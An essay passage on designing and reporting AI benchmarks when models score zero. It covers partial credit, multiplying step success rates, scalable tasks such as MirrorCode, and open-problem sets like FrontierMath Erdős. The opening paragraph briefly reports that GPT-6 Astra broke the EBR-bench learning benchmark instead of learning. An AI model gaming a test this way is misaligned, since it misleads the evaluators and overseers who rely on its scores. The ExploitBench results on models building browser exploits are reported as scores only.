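Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) provides newer evidence on a related skill, learning from mistakes. EBR-bench tests this by having models repeatedly play a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers. In July, Epoch found little evidence that models learned from their mistakes, and it presented the benchmark as a way to detect when that changes. By October, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, GPT-6 Astra had found "a creative way to break" the benchmark. A higher score might therefore come from breaking the benchmark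 rather than from learning.

The score of zero for memory also depends on what counts as memory. A model with a notes file could look up the grocery list, and a user might not care how it did so. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that putting everything into the model's input is inefficient and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context, as a month on a ward might. The dispute over the two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses is similar, and the same remedy would help here. Testers could publish one score with the notes file and one without.

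Taking the list from psychology avoids choosing skills by what models can do, but it introduces a different selection bias. The theory rests on factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for groups of tests on which the same people do well or badly. This method can find only abilities on which people differ. If almost every adult were equally good at something, there would be no statistical reason to include that ability in the theory, even if models lacked it.

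The list also leaves out physical skills and the specialised knowledge of particular jobs. It covers social skills only through narrower abilities, such as working out what somebody else believes, so a model could get all 100 points and still be bad at coaching a nurse.

The ten separate scores are more useful than either their total or their geometric mean. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a model with 90 points and no long-term memory would be severely limited, and they accept that other weights would be reasonable. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes that the total is an arithmetic mean and proposes a different measure. A geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, would give both models 0 because each has at least one score of 0, and this would hide all of the progress.

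This kind of testing needs no fixed set of questions. Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks, give examples and let evaluators grade models by hand with the best tests available. This makes scores easy to produce but hard to reproduce, since two evaluators may disagree. The scores can also hide gradual improvement. GPT-5 scored zero out of two points for visual reasoning, while *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, published in AI Frontiers, reports rapid improvement on SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning on which models still fall short of the average person.

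### Credit for part of a task

Partial credit makes this kind of improvement visible. ExploitBench, the test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, scores progress in five tiers. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* reports these results, which include occasional hints from people:

| Model | Average score (out of 16) | Top tier reached (of 41 flaws) |
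|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 9.90 | 21 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.51 | 2 |

Only GPT-5.5 reached the top tier, with two complete successes out of 41. A test that counted only complete successes would have given it about 5% and every other model zero, although GPT-5.5 earned a third of the available points. OpenAI later reported a perfect score for GPT-6 Astra. If the two set-ups were comparable, GPT-5.5's share of the points was a better early sign of that result than its rate of complete success.

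The average score is a poor guide to how often a model finishes. Mythos scored 1.8 times as many points as GPT-5.5 but reached the top tier more than ten times as often.

Rota-100 could give credit for each day that the ward stays staffed. A model that completes all 30 days in half of its attempts and fails on the first morning in the rest would then average about 15 days. So would a model that always fails after 15 days, even though it never completes a month.

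The average predicts completion best when a model is about equally likely to fail at each step. It predicts badly when one step stops every model. If the second model always fails on day 16 because it can't handle a request for parental leave, it could become much better at the first 15 days without ever finishing a month. Builders can guard against this by publishing how far each attempt got, which takes little extra work once they have the records.

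Points can also come mostly from the easy parts of a task. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that failed attempts on MirrorCode, a benchmark in which models rebuild existing programs, typically pass 90% or more of the tests. Less than 90% of the work may be done, because many tests may check the same common features, while the last few may need something the model's design can't support.

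Partial credit is easy to assign when a task has natural steps, like days on a ward. Otherwise, someone has to decide which intermediate achievements count, and a model that approaches the task differently may get less credit than it deserves.

### Estimating a success that nobody has seen

To estimate how often a model would complete a whole task, a tester could have the model repeat it more times, but rare successes take many attempts to find. The tester could instead measure the steps separately and multiply their success rates.

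Suppose a nurse calls in sick. The model has to notice the gap, work out who can legally cover it, persuade one of them, update the rota and tell the ward. If it succeeds at each step 30% of the time, and the steps are independent, its chance of completing all five is

0.3⁵ = 0.00243, or about 0.24%

A tester would need about 1,230 attempts at the whole task for a 95% chance of seeing one success. Testing each step 50 times takes only 250 shorter attempts, and the resulting estimated success rate on the whole task would usually fall between about 0.1% and 0.6%. This estimate is imprecise, but much more informative than recording only failures on the whole task.

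The calculation also shows how steady improvement on the steps can look like a sudden new skill when a benchmark counts only completed tasks. If a later model succeeds at each step 60% of the time, its chance of completing all five is about 7.8%, 32 times as high as before. At 90% per step, it is 59%.

Multiplying the average success rates for each step can give the wrong overall rate if the steps aren't independent. Suppose half the wards are easy, with a 55% success rate on each step, and half are hard, with a 5% rate. The average for each step is 30%, so multiplying the averages for all five steps gives an overall rate of about 0.24%. But the model completes all five steps on about 5% of the easy wards and almost none of the hard ones, so its actual overall rate is about 2.5%, about ten times higher.

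The estimate can also be too high. A model might persuade a nurse to cover a shift by promising her the weekend off, which leaves a gap that it can't legally fill. If every success at the third step ruins the fourth, the true success rate is zero, even though the model does well at both steps when a tester sets them up separately.

The exact rule uses the chance of passing each step after the model has passed the earlier ones:

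P(all five) = P(1) × P(2 after 1) × P(3 after 1 and 2) × …

A tester can measure these rates by saving the simulated ward whenever the model passes a step, then starting new attempts from the saved copies. Each later step then begins with the ward as the model left it, including any mistakes. But few attempts get far. If only three get past the third step, the estimates for the fourth and fifth are based on just three wards, however many times the tester restarts them.

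Before relying on such an estimate, a tester can try the method on a model that sometimes finishes the tasks. If multiplying the success rates of the steps gives 8% and the model actually completes 20% of the tasks, the estimate is too low. Estimates for weaker models that never finish may be too low for the same reason, though not necessarily by the same amount.

### Turning up the difficulty

A benchmark builder can also make the same kind of task in many sizes. Adamczewski wanted to be able to raise the difficulty indefinitely, and MirrorCode is his way of doing this for software. He told Epoch AI that MirrorCode's tasks could in principle range from ten-line programs to the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, which has tens of millions of lines.

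A series like this helps explain a score of zero on the hardest tasks. Suppose a model passes half of the Rota-100 tasks when they last a week, and its risk of failure is the same every day. It should then pass about 82% of weekend tasks and 5% of 30-day tasks, and the chance that it would fail all 100 of the 30-day tasks is only about 0.5%. If it fails them all, something about a month must be harder than a string of weeks, such as leave requests that pile up. The passes on shorter tasks also show that the grader and the harness work, at least at those lengths.

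While Epoch was still building MirrorCode, models passed many of the tasks that were meant to be hard. Because of this design, the builders could add larger programs instead of starting again. The Decoder reports that when the benchmark was released in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56% of it, GPT-5.5 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 32%. Models handled small programs reliably, but none solved any of the largest tasks. Epoch estimated that the best models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%.

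On the podcast, recorded before the release, Adamczewski guessed that models with a larger budget could manage everything up to about 100,000 lines. The released results don't refute this, since a still larger budget might help, but MirrorCode still has tasks at the top of its range that no model has completed.

The leading example in Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* is gotree, a set of biology tools with about 16,000 lines of code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251, work that Epoch believes would take an engineer without AI between two and 17 weeks. According to a footnote, the best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and failed one rare case in a command for editing dates. MirrorCode requires every test to pass, so none of them counts as a solution. Epoch reasonably calls the result near-perfect, but readers who saw only the benchmark's pass rate wouldn't know about it, because that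 rate counts these versions as failures.

Large tasks are expensive to test. One attempt ran for 19 days and cost $2,600. Adamczewski was the project's main experienced engineer, and he thinks adding two more would have sped the project up considerably.

The scores also depend on which program sizes are included. The full benchmark has 25 programs, but Epoch AI's regular leaderboard leaves out the ten small ones. If every program counted equally, a model that rebuilt all ten would get 40 points from them. Removing them leaves more room for improvement, even though the models haven't changed. The leaderboard also allows up to ten billion tokens per attempt, compared with one billion for most tasks in the original study. Epoch warns readers not to compare the two sets of scores.

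Another weakness is that models may have seen the original programs in training, since most of the code is public. Epoch checked for signs of memorisation and found that models rebuilt some programs that showed none and failed on others that did. It concludes that memorisation may have helped but didn't dominate the results.

The approach works only when a builder can make a task harder without changing the skill it tests. A builder can do this with a larger program or a longer rota, but coaching has no equally obvious scale, because a conversation with a discouraged nurse doesn't necessarily get harder as it gets longer.

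### Problems that nobody has solved

Mathematics has problems that no one has solved, such as those in FrontierMath: Open Problems, where a program called a verifier checks each proposed solution. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) explains that an editorial board of mathematicians helped sort the problems by importance, since some solutions may matter far more than others.

On a benchmark like this, a single solution can be informative even when the overall score is near zero. The first problem AI solved, for example, was a conjecture that Will Brian and Paul Larson had published in 2019. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that they failed to solve it then and in several later attempts. Brian had classed it as "Moderately Interesting" and expected a solution to be publishable in a standard specialist journal.

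A failure is less informative. Epoch AI normally gives a model four attempts at each problem, with up to a million output tokens per attempt, and a mathematician must confirm a solution before it enters the main chart. Four failures only put an upper bound of 53% on the model's chance of solving that problem in one attempt. The token budget is also a ten-thousandth of what MirrorCode's leaderboard allows, so a model that fails here might succeed with a larger one.

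The verifiers limit what the set can include, because a program can check a construction or a counterexample much more easily than a long argument. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) loosens this restriction by asking for a proof in Lean, a computer language in which software can check every step. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 problems for their interest and difficulty from 652 open problems posed by Paul Erdős. A model succeeds by proving or disproving the conjecture, so nobody has to know in advance whether it is true.

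In the first results, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%). It had one attempt at each, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, so testing a model on the whole set can cost up to $20,400. Repeated attempts would cost far more. If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, a tester could spend $90,000 on that problem for a 95% chance of seeing a success.

Epoch AI (2026) has since listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, counting every solution by anyone, with or without AI. The evidence that at least a quarter of the problems are solvable therefore came after the test, and it doesn't show that they can be solved within $300 and 72 hours. Every model Epoch has evaluated so far has a published knowledge cutoff that predates these solutions, but later models may have been trained on them. A model could then score 25% by recalling the 17 proofs and writing them in Lean.

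The low score at launch is partly due to how the problems were chosen. The set contains only problems still open in August 2026, which excludes any that AI had already solved. In May, for example, OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample to Erdős's 1946 "unit distance" conjecture (Quanta Magazine, *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*), so that problem could not be included. This resembles adversarial filtering, except that problems solved by humans were excluded too. Bloom's preference for difficult problems probably lowered the score further, so 3% is not an estimate for all 652 problems.

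Lean doesn't remove selection either. Somebody has to state the problem in Lean, and the model has to write its whole proof there. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* lists this extra burden among the benchmark's limitations. A model that found a correct proof but couldn't translate it into Lean would fail, although mathematicians would credit it with the discovery. The problems no longer have to be ones that people can solve, but somebody must still be able to check the solutions. Solutions are easier to check in mathematics than in most fields, and ward management, for example, has no tool like Lean.

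Other technical tasks avoid both the floor and the ceiling because they reward small improvements and have no highest score. Epoch AI gives the example of AlgoTune, which measures how much AI can speed up numerical programs. A model can keep raising its score after it overtakes people. This works for speed because faster is always better, but adding nurses to a hospital shift eventually stops improving care.

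### Publishing tests before they are finished

The methods above give benchmark builders something to report besides scores of zero. They help the public only if builders and companies publish the results.

Burnham suggests that builders start with a "trial balloon", a few tasks near the hard end of what they plan, and publish these while they work on the rest. He says a task could be the basis of a benchmark if people would want AI to do it and half a day of trying doesn't get a model to do it. Adamczewski thinks builders have tended to work in private for months because benchmarks came out of academia, where people wait for a polished paper. Epoch followed its own advice when it released Open Problems as a pilot, as Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* describes.

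Burnham mainly wants to protect builders from spending six months on a test that models have already mastered. Early release would also help when every model fails. The group behind Rota-100 could publish its first ten tasks and the five scores of zero before deciding whether to build the other 90. Even if it then gave up, the result would be public. The evidence would be weak, because ten failures leave an upper bound of 26% on a model's success rate. Releasing tasks early also gives them more time to get into training data.

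Companies could adopt the rule behind TESS, the archive of survey experiments, and commit to tests before seeing the results. Before finishing a model's training, a company would publish a list of benchmarks, with the harness, budget and number of attempts for each, and promise to report every score. This would cost little beyond running the tests, but the company would lose some control over its announcement. It could still fill the list with tests it expected to do well on, but readers would at least see when a result was missing.

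Open mathematical problems show why the number of attempts belongs on the list. The most impressive results have come from inside AI companies, and Epoch AI complains that these companies have disclosed little about the experiments behind them. A company that solves one famous problem may have tried three or 3,000. Anyone can buy access to the verifiers for Open Problems, and Epoch AI's *Open Problems* states that OpenAI is the only buyer so far. A buyer can check its solutions privately and announce only the successes. On the Erdős set, by contrast, Epoch runs every model on the same published problems with the same budget, so readers can see that GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and failed on 66.

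Outsiders can make the commitment for the companies in this way, but someone has to pay for the runs. The outsiders also need access to the models, so a company can still keep its strongest unreleased model out of the comparison.

A builder who reports that models score zero on a test also needs to show that the test works. Several groups already do this. For example, ARC Prize uses human players, and Zhang and colleagues use a signal-analysis program. Epoch has started Benchmark Reviews, which Stewart describes as an auditing initiative to provide consistent information on benchmark quality. An outside audit could make a score of zero easier to believe, since a test's builders have an interest in defending it.

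The proof need not cover every task. If ten months were picked at random from Rota-100 and the ward manager completed all ten under the models' conditions, that would give 95% confidence that she could complete at least about 74 of the 100. Broken months could then explain only a minority of each model's failures, and the check would cost a tenth as much as having her attempt every month.
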